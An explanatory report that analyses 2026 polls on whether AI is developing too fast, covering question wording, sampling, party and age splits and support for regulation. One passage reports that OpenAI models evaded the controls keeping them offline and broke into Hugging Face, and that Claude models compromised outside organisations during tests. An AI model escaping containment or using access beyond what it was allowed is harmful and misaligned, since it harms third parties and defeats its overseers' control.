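# Public Opinion on the Pace of AI Development, and Whether an Unorganised Majority Opposes It

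## What is the claim about a majority against fast AI development?

Since 2023, pollsters in the United States have asked the public about how fast companies are developing artificial intelligence (AI). In the standard version, the pace question, they ask whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed. In late September 2026 the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, a joint venture of the Associated Press news agency and the research organisation NORC, asked American adults a question of this kind, and 64% answered "too fast", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). That share of the country's roughly 270 million adults would be more than 170 million people.

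Few of the people who oppose fast AI development join protests. About 400 people joined one in San Francisco in July 2026, according to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race': Workers, students protest at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's US offices* (2026). In London, where concern is also high, a march on 21 November drew roughly 1,000 people, according to ETV Bharat's *'One Of The Most Pressing Issues:' Protesters March Against AI In London* (2026), and another on 5 December drew hundreds.

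Some campaigners explain the gap by saying that a majority already opposes fast AI development and lacks only an organisation and a shared name for its concern. Sceptics look at the same gap and doubt that there is much of a majority to organise. The campaigners' claim holds four statements, and each can be true or false whatever the fate of the others:

1. A majority exists. More than half of adults hold the view, and would hold it if no pollster had called.
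2. The majority objects to the pace of development, and not only to particular uses of AI, such as chatbots in schools or software that replaces truck drivers.
3. The majority is unorganised. Most people who hold the view belong to no group that acts on it.
4. The majority has no name for its concern, in the way that "environmentalist" names one, so people who share it have trouble recognising one another.

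Two people whom the Associated Press interviewed for its story on the poll worry about AI without clearly objecting to its speed. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, fears most for his job and pictures self-driving trucks running day and night on the interstate. It is hard to tell whether he objects to the speed of AI research or to one product of it, and he may never have needed to decide. Kelly Opp, a retirement-age Republican in New Mexico, worries that AI will make people lazy and weaken their personal connections, but said "the speed doesn't really bother me". People can also be organised around an AI issue other than its pace. A News reported in *Hundreds march in London demanding government regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) that the December march included groups organised to fight local data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs.

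### Who makes the claim

A commenter on the web forum LessWrong argued that polls already show that most people favour caution about AI, but that they lack common knowledge, meaning that each needs to know the others agree. The comment was a response to a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. MIRI warns that superintelligence, meaning AI that would far exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, could kill everyone. Its post, *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), urged people who share that fear to voice it without embarrassment, arguing that its key elements are "straightforward and sensible and widely supported". The person debating the commenter admitted to being confused that the same opinion seemed to be held by both a tiny minority and a majority.

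A commenter from Spain, also replying to *A case for courage*, disagreed that the public had got that far, writing that most Europeans "simply aren't familiar with AI risk arguments" and so neither discuss them nor press politicians about them. If that is right, a European majority for slowing AI development would have to be based on concerns other than the dangers MIRI has in mind.

The fullest version of the argument appeared in spring 2026 in Transformer, a publication about AI and politics. *The AI safety movement needs normies* ("normies" is slang for ordinary people outside a subculture) held that "the vast majority of Americans" do not want AI to continue on its present course. It argued that researchers who worry about catastrophe have spent years talking privately to officials and executives, leaving public anger to lobbyists, populists and a few violent individuals. John Sherman,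 who runs a group called the AI Risk Network, told the magazine that people already think superintelligence is bad, and that the task is to persuade them "that they can make a difference". Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First expects large protests over jobs, surveillance, children and data centres, and sees all four as symptoms of unaccountable billionaires having too much power.

The article also includes material that weakens its case. In a 2025 poll by the group Seismic, existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity, ranked last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. Transformer concluded that safety campaigners need allies. But the ranking also means that a majority unhappy with AI's "trajectory" may not share the campaigners' reasons and may want different remedies. Anton Leicht, a commentator who opposes building a popular movement, argued that popular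 demands, such as a moratorium on data centres, do not necessarily make good policy, and that a broad coalition could end up not campaigning on extreme risks at all. He thinks most people "vaguely support AI regulation", and that a clumsy movement could lose even that support.

Maxime Fournes, who heads the campaign group PauseAI, argues that people with different motives can still share an objection to the pace of AI development. At a London protest in February 2026, he listed the crowd's concerns, among them safety, labour, art and democracy, and told them they had "all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down", according to Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'*. But he was describing a few hundred people who had chosen to attend a protest about pace, so his remark is weak evidence of what people who did not attend think.

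The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit known for its criticism of social media, has proposed the missing name. In its podcast episode *Here's Our Roadmap to a Better AI Future*, co-founder Tristan Harris used the label "the human movement" for scattered acts, including graffiti on a New York advertisement for an AI product, a dance party where guests hand in their phones, employees threatening to resign over mass surveillance, and national bans on social media for children. His colleague Aza Raskin added smiling at a baby on an aeroplane, and offered a test: "Are you pro human? Are you pro machine?" Like the LessWrong commenter, Harris expects people to act once everyone knows that everyone else sees the problem. The label is broad enough to include nearly anybody, so membership is almost no evidence of a person's views on the speed of frontier AI, the most capable models at a given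 time.

A looser version of the claim has also appeared in the mainstream press. Axios wrote in *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) that if AI were a candidate for office, "it would be losing in a landslide". The article blamed fears about jobs, electricity bills, the environment and the further enrichment of the wealthy. These are complaints about AI's effects, and the campaigners' argument is weakest in assuming that they amount to a view about pace.

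### The sceptics' reading

A rival account emphasises that people use AI despite disliking it. Daniel (2026) makes this point in the title of *AI is just another technology Americans don't like but can't stop using*, which points readers to a Washington Post interview with the MIT political scientist Adam Berinsky. In the survey behind Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), majorities said that AI is advancing too quickly, while about half of adults used chatbots and roughly a quarter used them every day.

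Americans who worry about using AI are almost as likely to use it weekly as those who don't. Search Engine Journal's *Your Audience Uses AI But Doesn't Trust It* reported figures that the polling company YouGov published in October 2026. Of American adults with at least one concern about using AI, 55% used it weekly, compared with 61% of the small group with no concerns. A sceptic would therefore say that answering "too fast" sounds prudent and commits the speaker to nothing. Some people who give that answer may have had no opinion until they were asked, and survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. Others may mean it but care far more about rent or health care, in which case the opinion is real but the issue has low salience, meaning it carries little weight compared with others.

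Defenders of the majority claim reply that people can use a product and still want its makers restrained. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The AI Industry Thinks It Has a PR Problem*, written after the November 2026 elections, noted a considerable overlap between Americans who use AI daily and Americans who want the industry "brought to heel". It argued that these people know the trade-offs and are telling companies which ones they accept. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* lends this some support, since 48% of daily users called themselves worried, compared with half of all adults.

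That reply seems right but incomplete. Chatbot use is poor evidence about whether people want development to slow, because one person giving up a chatbot would not slow it. The lack of visible action is better evidence for the sceptics, though it too has more than one explanation. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," Theusch told the Associated Press. People who feel powerless and people who do not care both stay at home, so counting marchers cannot distinguish them. Researchers could do so by testing whether answers hold when questions are reworded, and whether people act when someone offers them a plausible way to have an effect.

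### From the pause letter to the White House Accord

The demand to slow down gained wide public attention in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. Proposals for a pause like this usually call for it to last until a safety condition is met. No major company paused.

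By August that year, a polling nonprofit, the AI Policy Institute, had a survey in which 72% of American voters favoured slowing AI down and 8% favoured speeding it up. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* contrasted this result with the mood in the technology industry, where talk of slowing down had been "practically taboo" a few months before. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, saw it as a sign of "a divergence between elite opinion and popular opinion". The claim that polls show a majority against fast AI development therefore dates from soon after the pause letter, before any of the incidents described below.

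In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence. It went beyond a six-month pause and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The institute had commissioned a survey of 2,000 American adults, which finished that month.

The dangers became less hypothetical on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a widely used online repository of AI software. The company called this an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explained that staff had been testing the models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards. The models got around the controls that kept them off the internet,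 exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure and reached Hugging Face's systems from there. Days after the first disclosure, Anthropic reported that three versions of Claude had compromised three outside organisations during similar tests, after a configuration error gave the models internet access.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining (the first and largest stage of building a model), announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (MPR News, 2026) carried the story nationally. Coxon wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and suggested that preventing a global race might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities" (Nairametrics, *Anthropic researcher quits,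 warns AI labs are 'gambling with our lives'*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the work of making models behave as intended) at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026).

By then AI companies were also calling for a slowdown. Anthropic had asked for a coordinated and verifiable way to slow development, and the Los Angeles Times reported that leaders of frontier AI companies wanted time for regulation to catch up. In September OpenAI cancelled the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model over safety concerns. President Donald Trump resisted a slowdown, arguing that it would give China the advantage. On 29 September the White House and major AI companies settled on the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that provides for internal and external reviews, according to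 *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026).

AP-NORC conducted its interviews from 24 to 28 September, after the summer's break-ins and Coxon's resignation but before the signing. Its 64% is not directly comparable with the 72% of August 2023, so the lower figure doesn't show that opinion has softened. The earlier poll covered voters rather than all adults and asked what they wanted done about the speed of AI, whereas AP-NORC asked how they judged it.

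### How a poll is made

A poll estimates what a whole population thinks from the answers of one or two thousand people. It works if those people resemble the rest, and pollsters have two main ways of recruiting them. A probability panel is recruited at random, for instance from a list of home addresses, so that nearly everyone had a known chance of being asked. AP-NORC uses one called AmeriSpeak, and Pew also recruits at random. An opt-in panel is made up of volunteers, who often get small rewards. YouGov draws on volunteers, and so did a Rutgers survey of 5,154 adults in the summer of 2026.

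Neither kind of group matches the country exactly, so pollsters weight the answers. Suppose adults under 30 make up 20% of the population but only 10% of respondents. Each young respondent then counts twice, and each older one counts for slightly less than one person. The AP-NORC Center's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026) lists the 2024 presidential vote among the traits it adjusts for, with target shares taken from the election results and a large government survey. Weighting can correct only for differences that a pollster has measured. If people with strong feelings about technology are more likely to join online panels, and no official statistic records such feelings, the results will still be distorted after weighting.

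The margin of error is the range within which a result would normally vary by chance, given the number of people asked. For a simple random sample, the usual formula is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of respondents. At p = 0.5 and n = 2,000, the margin is 2.2 percentage points, the figure printed in the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). With 1,000 respondents, the margin for a result of 64% would be about 3 points, so chance alone is very unlikely to have turned a minority into a majority that size. Weighting widens the range, because counting some people more than others makes the sample only as precise as a smaller one.

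These calculations assume random selection. The formula gives the Rutgers sample a margin of only 1.4 points, but its respondents were volunteers, and adding more volunteers doesn't make them more typical of the public. The Future of Life Institute's pollster said it selected every respondent at random, using text messages and a panel. If the panel was made up of volunteers, selecting from it at random would still produce a sample of volunteers, so a reader would need to know how it was built before giving the 2.2-point margin much weight.

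Whoever pays for a poll usually has a say in the questions and in which results to publish. The AI Policy Institute advocates "a more cautious path" for AI. TIME reported in *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans in the institute's June 2024 poll preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to moving "as fast as possible" to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The words "careful" and "controlled" present the first option favourably. Even so, the institute's director, Daniel Colson, concluded only that voters want a middle path with guardrails and do not see stopping AI as an option.

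Pollsters who aren't campaigning on AI get similar answers, at least on pace. In a May 2026 poll for The Economist, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Americans said AI was advancing too fast, and a majority of Pew's random sample agreed. Sponsorship may affect how one-sided public opinion looks and which policies the public appears to favour, but it cannot explain why "too fast" is the most common answer.

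## How many people say AI is developing too fast?

Pollsters asked Americans about the pace of AI development at least five times in 2026. Between 60% and 71% of respondents said AI was moving too fast, and no more than 8% said it was moving too slowly. The share who said "too fast" depended on how the question was worded and whether people could say they weren't sure, and probably also on how the pollster recruited respondents.

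Fox News polled first, in January. A Democratic and a Republican polling firm jointly surveyed registered voters drawn at random from a national voter file, interviewing most of them by telephone. According to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* (2026), 60% said the use of AI was moving too quickly, 6% too slowly, and "3 in 10" at the right pace. Bevan (2026), in *To AI or Not To AI?*, puts the last group at one in three. Since 60% and 6% leave only 34%, both figures are probably rounded from a number in the low thirties, which would mean that very few voters declined to choose.

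Pew Research Center followed in February with the largest sample of the year. YouGov polled for The Economist in early May, and again three weeks later with different wording. It recruits volunteers for these polls, according to the method note for another May survey in the series (YouGov, 2026). AP-NORC's poll came last, in September, and *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives its sample and method.

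| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Recruitment | Margin of error (points) | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Random, from a voter file | ±3 | 60% | about 3 in 10 | 6% | not reported |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | 5,119 adults | Probability panel | ±1.6 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| The Economist/YouGov | 9–11 May | 1,549 adult citizens | Opt-in panel | ±3.5 | 71% | 27% | 2% | not offered |
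| The Economist/YouGov | 29 May–1 June | 1,604 adult citizens | Opt-in panel | ±3.5 | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
| AP-NORC, in Labow | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Probability panel | ±2.9 | 64% | 27% | 8% | not reported |

Even on the least favourable reading, the table shows a majority who think AI is developing too fast. If the Fox poll overstated the share by its full margin of error, the true figure among voters would be 57%. If all of Pew's unsure respondents thought the pace was fine, 63% would still think it too fast.

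The survey's weak point is nonresponse. Pew recruits at random, but only 12% of the people it approached answered the recruitment survey. Of those it then invited to join the panel, 74% agreed; 40% of that group were still active by February, and 87% of the panel members sampled for this survey completed it. Multiplied together, these rates come to 3%. Pew weights the respondents on an unusually long list of traits, including religion, volunteering and how often people use the internet, which should correct for some of the ways they differ from people who don't take surveys. For the majority to disappear, the missing 97% would have to be about 13 points less likely to say "too fast" than otherwise similar people who take part. That is possible, but there is no evidence for it, and pollsters who found their respondents through postal addresses, voter files and online sign-ups all found a majority.

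### Why the figures run from 60% to 71%

The most obvious possible explanation for the differences between the polls is whether they offered a "not sure" option. Pew did, and 16% of respondents chose it. YouGov did not in May, so everyone had to pick a speed, and "too fast" reached its highest share of the year. The other two polls seem to have worked more like YouGov's May poll. AP-NORC's published answers add up to 99%, including the 27% for "about right" reported by the Los Angeles Times.

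Excluding people who answered "not sure" widens the polls' range for "too fast" from 11 points to 14, so those answers can't fully explain why the polls differ. Among people who chose a speed, 75% chose "too fast" in Pew's survey (63 out of 84), 74% in YouGov's June poll, 71% in its May poll, 65% in AP-NORC's and about 61% in Fox's.

Of the two polls at the bottom of that list, Fox asked about AI in the United States, and AP-NORC's summary of its own question refers to AI technology "in the U.S." These polls also recorded the most "too slow" answers, 6% and 8%, compared with 1% or 2% in the Pew and YouGov polls. Mentioning the country may remind some people of the race with China and make them readier to say that their own side is moving too slowly, but nobody has tested this. Fox also interviewed only registered voters and asked about the use of AI rather than its development.

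Pew asked the plainest question, "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing...", followed by the options, which left respondents to decide what AI is. In the same survey, Pew asked what type of AI first came to mind, and 29% named chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction, 7% images and videos, and 6% generative AI or language models. Hardly anybody mentioned AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own and caused the trouble at Hugging Face some months later. So many of the 63% who said AI is advancing too quickly may have been thinking of the AI they see on their phones.

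### Did opinion change between May and June?

YouGov's two polls for The Economist came three weeks apart and used the same panel. "Too fast" fell from 71% to 65%. Both figures carry sampling error, so the difference between them is less certain than either one, and the usual margin for a difference between two random samples is:

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

With 71% of 1,549 respondents in May and 65% of 1,604 in June, the formula gives a margin of 3.2 points on the difference, and the 6-point fall is well outside that. This margin is too small, however, because the formula ignores weighting. It would give each poll a margin of about 2.5 points, but YouGov reports 3.5. A random sample of only 784 people would have that margin, since (0.98/0.035)² = 784. (The 0.98 is 1.96 multiplied by 0.5, the value at which the margin is widest.) Using 784 for both sample sizes raises the margin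 on the difference to 4.6 points.

The fall still exceeds it. Rounding could hide a true difference as small as 5 points, which would barely exceed it. Chance alone would produce a 6-point gap about one time in a hundred. The calculation is rough because it treats YouGov's volunteers as a random sample, but the difference is probably not due to chance in who answered.

The change in the question is the more likely cause. In May YouGov asked "How do you feel about the pace at which AI is advancing?" and offered three answers. In June it asked whether AI was advancing too quickly or too slowly, and added "Don't know", which 12% chose. Compared with May, "too fast" fell by 6 points, "right pace" by 5 and "too slow" by 1, a total of 12. Excluding "Don't know" answers, 71% said "too fast" in May and 74% in June, a difference within the margin of error. These polls therefore give no evidence that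 opinion changed in those three weeks.

If similar people answered both times, about one in twelve of those who said "too fast" in May would have said "don't know" had YouGov offered that option, compared with nearly one in five of those who said "right pace". Satisfaction with the current speed therefore seems to be the less firmly held view, contrary to sceptics who suppose that only the worried answers are weakly held. The comparison doesn't show how firmly the remaining 65% who say "too fast" hold their view.

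### What "too fast" does not imply

*The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University, 2026) reports a March telephone poll that asked 1,397 randomly dialled adults whether AI was moving faster than they had expected. It found that 51% said it was, 38% said about as fast and 8% said not as fast. The question measures surprise. If Pew's 63% is right, at least 12% of adults think AI is advancing too quickly without saying that it is moving faster than they expected.

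"Too fast" is a milder judgement than "harmful". In Pew's February survey, 63% of American adults said AI was advancing too quickly, and 40% expected it to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years. So at least 23% think AI is advancing too quickly but don't expect it to have a negative effect. These people might be the most persuadable part of the majority or the least committed, and the survey results are consistent with either.

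Most people who say AI is developing too fast do not seem to share the belief that motivates many campaigners. In a June poll for The Economist, YouGov asked respondents whether they agreed that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on earth will die, a claim adapted from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The results were 22% agreeing, 50% disagreeing and the rest unsure, while 65% said AI was advancing too quickly. At least 43% of adult citizens therefore think AI is advancing too quickly but do not agree that superintelligence would kill everyone.

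### Who holds the view

The most consistent split in the polls is that women are more likely than men to say AI is moving too fast. Pew found that 68% of women and a smaller majority of men (58%) said so, while men were about 10 points more likely to call the pace right. Fox found a gap in the same direction, and in Quinnipiac's poll 56% of women but only 45% of men said AI was moving faster than they had expected. Men are also more likely to have heard a lot about AI (55% against 41%) and to use chatbots every day (27% against 20%), so familiarity may explain some of the difference.

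Pew found that majorities of White, Hispanic, Asian and Black adults say AI is advancing too quickly, with the smallest majority, a little more than half, among Black adults. About six in ten Asian adults say so, even though they use chatbots the most and are the only one of the four groups in which more people expect AI to benefit them personally (41%) than to harm them (20%). Finding AI useless therefore doesn't explain their view.

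Poll results differ on whether older people are more likely to say AI is developing too fast. YouGov (2026) reported that in May, 79% of Americans aged 65 and over said "too fast", compared with 64% of those under 30. Fox found the same pattern in January. Pew found almost no difference, with every age group between 61% and 65%. The Los Angeles Times reported that in September, people under 30 expressed more concern than people aged 60 or older.

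Small samples explain only part of this. Under-30s made up a fifth of YouGov's sample, and after allowing for weighting they are equivalent to about 157 randomly chosen people, which gives a margin of error of 7 or 8 points. The margin for the oldest group is about 6 points. The gap between the two groups is 15 points, which is larger than its margin of about 10. Pew's groups were much larger (723 people under 30 and 1,290 aged 65 or over), so its finding that the two groups answered almost alike is more reliable.

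The two may differ because older people are much more often unsure about AI, and YouGov's May poll had no "Don't know" option. In Pew's survey, 21% of those aged 65 and over could not say whether AI would be good or bad for society, against 8% of those under 30. If most unsure older people chose "too fast", the cautious-sounding answer, in the YouGov poll, the oldest group would look more worried than it is. This can be only part of the explanation, because an age gap remained in YouGov's June poll, which did offer "Don't know". In that poll, 28% of adults under 45 said the pace was about right, compared with 18% of older adults.

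It does not explain the AP-NORC result, since that poll also seems to have left little room for unsure answers, and young people came out as more worried. The timing of the polls may matter, because young adults have soured on AI faster than anyone else. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who say AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. In May, YouGov found that 60% of young adults worried about AI taking jobs that they or their families depend on, more than in any other age group, but they were the least likely to say AI was moving too fast. By late September, after a summer of incidents, that may have changed. The published accounts of the AP-NORC poll give no percentages by age, so the reversal could also be slight. Young people who volunteer for an online panel may also be more at ease with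 technology than those AP-NORC found by random selection.

In every poll that published figures by age, a majority of each age group said AI is developing "too fast", so these results would not support a strategy that relies on one generation.

### The party gap

In February Bevan could write that AI had not become a partisan issue, "at least not yet". The figures on pace since then are these:

| | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Gap between the parties |
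|---|---|---|---|---|
| May, YouGov | 77% | 69% | 68% | 9 points |
| June, YouGov | 71% | 59% | 66% | 5 points |
| September, Labow | 76% | not reported | 54% | 22 points |

May and September make the better comparison, because respondents in both had little or no opportunity to say they weren't sure. The share of Democrats saying AI is developing too fast barely changed, from 77% to 76%. The change was among Republicans, whose share fell from 68% to 54%. Given the group sizes, chance could account for a change of about 8 points among Republicans, so a 14-point fall needs another explanation.

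One possible explanation is President Trump's opposition to a slowdown that might help China. In the AP-NORC poll, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to rate competing with countries such as China and growing the economy as highly important. Republicans who had no particular view of AI's speed in the spring may have learned Trump's position over the summer.

Pew's questions on trust show a similar partisan sorting already under way. Between 2024 and February 2026, as the government changed hands, the share of Republicans and Republican-leaning independents who lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI fell from 70% to 61%. Among Democrats and Democratic leaners, it rose 20 points to 74%. The parties were about equally distrustful of the companies that develop AI in 2024, but by 2026, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence in them.

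The difference may come from the wording. AP-NORC asked about the United States and YouGov did not, and if naming the country makes people think of China, it probably does so more often for Republicans. The two pollsters also recruit in different ways and may classify independents differently. Many pollsters, including Pew, count independents who lean towards a party with its members, whereas YouGov's figures list independents separately. Only a pollster who repeats the same question on the same panel could separate a real shift from these differences.

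If the shift is real, it weakens campaigners' claim that a majority across party lines holds this view. The claim was well supported in the spring, but the evidence for it is weaker now. Although 54% of Republicans hold the view, the margin of error for a group that size is perhaps 5 points, so it might be a minority view within the party.

### Human control and the parties

In September, AP-NORC also listed several aims the US government might have in its approach to AI and asked adults how important each one was. About 8 in 10 said that keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting American workers. Most also gave that rating to limiting environmental harm and to economic growth. About half gave it to technological innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

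Respondents could call every aim important, because the poll did not make them choose between aims. Still, about 80% supported human control and less than 50% supported competition with China, so they were not simply approving everything. The two top-rated aims also had similar support in both parties, while the parties were 22 points apart on the speed of AI development. Agreement on keeping control of AI is therefore stronger in this poll than agreement on its speed. Even people who support rapid progress can favour human control.

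Neither party has a clear lead in public trust on AI. Asked which party they trusted to do a better job, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans, 39% neither, and nearly 2 in 10 both equally. Only about half of those who identify with a party thought their own would do better. On Trump's handling of AI, 31% approved and 67% disapproved. Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher who uses AI to prepare assignments, told the Associated Press that the president's approach frustrated her but that she doubted the Democrats would do better. She said she would assume that politicians were just sitting there "until I see anything coming from anyone."

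This result is the best support in the poll for calling the majority unorganised. When one party is clearly identified with a position, voters who share it can express it by supporting that party, but on AI neither party has a lead larger than the margin of error. However, many people would also answer "neither" if they had paid little attention to what either party proposes, and distrust of both parties is common on many other subjects.

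### Worry since 2021

Nobody has asked the pace question in the same words for long enough to show a trend. Pew's published results give only the February 2026 reading for its version. For a longer view, the nearest thing is a question that Pew has asked since 2021, on whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center (2026) gives the whole series:

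| Survey | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Pew worded the question differently in 2021, but the large change came later. The concerned share grew by 14 points between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, and a fall in the share with mixed feelings accounted for two-thirds of that growth. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and the pause letter and its publicity came in March 2023, so either or both could have caused the rise.

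The share of adults who are mainly worried has been flat since then. Over the same three years, the share who had heard a lot about AI rose from 33% to 48%, and chatbots went from a novelty to something half the country uses. This is some evidence against the view, held by some campaigners, that spreading information will enlarge the majority, and also against the view that familiarity will shrink it.

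Other polls show different trends. In surveys by Bentley University and Gallup, the share of people who said AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Another 52% say it does equal amounts of both. Quinnipiac asks a similar question about people's day-to-day lives, and the share answering "more harm than good" rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Axios cites YouGov figures in which negative views of AI rose from 34% to just over 50% in three years.

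These results can be reconciled because the polls offer different answer choices. Pew and Gallup include a middle answer, which more than a third of respondents choose. Quinnipiac offers only a positive and a negative answer, so a person who shifts from mildly positive to mildly negative changes sides in its figures but stays in the middle category in Pew's. Quinnipiac's share with no opinion also fell from 18% to 11%, and most of those people presumably became negative. Together, the polls suggest that the core of worried people has stayed about the same size since 2023, while less certain people have become more negative during the past year or so.

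Only one of the five pace polls, AP-NORC's in September, came after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Pew's latest reading dates from 22–28 June, a few weeks before the disclosure. AP-NORC found 64% saying "too fast", near the middle of the four earlier polls' range of 60% to 71%. The polls differ in wording and recruitment, so this comparison is a poor measure of how the summer's incidents affected opinion, but a large rise in public alarm should still have been visible. If the incidents changed anything, it may have been how strongly people held a view they already had, which the pace question does not measure.

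### Outside the United States

All of the polls so far cover one country, so they don't show whether majorities in Britain, the European Union, China or India share the view. One recent comparison comes from Russia, where the polling firm Russian Field and the science website Naked Science surveyed 1,800 adults online from 3 to 6 November 2026, according to the newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda (2026). They asked whether fears that the further development of AI could slip out of human control were justified or exaggerated. Of those who answered, 18% called the fears definitely justified, 41% somewhat justified, 24% somewhat exaggerated and 7% definitely exaggerated, while 10% found it hard to say.

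The first two groups add up to 59%, which the newspaper rounded up to "more than 60%". A share of 59% is a clear majority, given the published margin of error of 2.31 points. That margin is exactly what the simple formula gives for 1,800 randomly chosen people, so it doesn't account for weighting or for how an online survey finds its respondents.

This 59% is not comparable with AP-NORC's 64%, because the Russian respondents judged whether a fear was reasonable and gave no opinion on speed. Somebody could call the fear justified and still want Russia to develop AI faster, so that other countries do not control it first. The nearest American equivalent is the statement about superintelligence killing everyone, which 22% accepted, but that is a far stronger claim than that AI might escape control. A poll that used the same question in both countries could easily find them closer together or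 further apart than these numbers suggest.

The age pattern is easier to compare because it depends less on the exact wording. The share of Russians who thought the fears justified rose with age, from 49% among those aged 18 to 29 to 55% among those aged 30 to 44, 62% among those aged 45 to 59, and 68% among those over 60. In the oldest group, 24% called the fears exaggerated, compared with 41% in the youngest. YouGov found the same age pattern in May when it asked Americans about the pace of AI development, but AP-NORC found the opposite in September.

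## Do people want AI slowed, paused, regulated or stopped?

Someone who says AI is developing too fast may want Congress to ban superintelligence, or may only want companies to test chatbots before schools buy them. Answers to the pace question don't distinguish between these views, but pollsters have also asked about remedies. From mildest to strongest, the remedies are more regulation, slowing down, pausing, and ending AI research altogether.

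### More regulation

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the plainest wording on regulation. It reports two surveys by the centre, which is based at the University of Pennsylvania. In February and March 2026, the centre asked a probability panel of 1,330 adults whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI. Of these, 65% said too little, 26% said about right and 8% said too much. The centre asked largely the same people again in June and July, and 68% said too little, a change within the margin of error.

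Quinnipiac (2026) got a higher figure in March by asking whether the government was "doing enough to regulate the use of AI, or not". Only 13% said yes, and 74% said no. In Annenberg's survey at about the same time, 34% either accepted the present amount of regulation or wanted less. So about a fifth of adults seem to accept the government's record when they can answer "about the right amount", but not when they are asked whether it is doing enough.

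The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos of a probability panel of 2,545 adults. Two-thirds said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI, including 80% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Demand for regulation had therefore reached about two-thirds before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and was still at that level three months afterwards.

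Support for regulation also persists after people hear an argument against it. In a survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025), respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities of both parties then favoured all five domestic regulation proposals taken from Congress.

Regulation has broad support. Even among the heaviest AI users in Annenberg's summer survey, 63% said the government had done too little. Support is broad partly because regulation can mean many things, including rules that would not change the pace of frontier development, such as one about children's chatbots.

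Voters agree much less about who should do the regulating. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a Fox News poll in which 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. About 1 in 10 wanted no regulation. When Annenberg asked whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, a third weren't sure. Still, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reported that 77% of registered voters called federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent.

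### Careful development and slower development

Large majorities choose caution over speed when they have to pick one. In the same December 2025 Fox poll, of 1,001 registered voters, about 8 in 10 preferred a careful approach to manage potential risks to the United States, and about 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. In a Harris poll in Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77% wanted companies to create AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, and 23% wanted speed even if that led to mistakes.

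AI companies readily call themselves careful. A voter who thinks the companies are already careful enough could choose the cautious option in the Fox poll and want nothing to change, so the 8 in 10 who chose it may not all want a slowdown.

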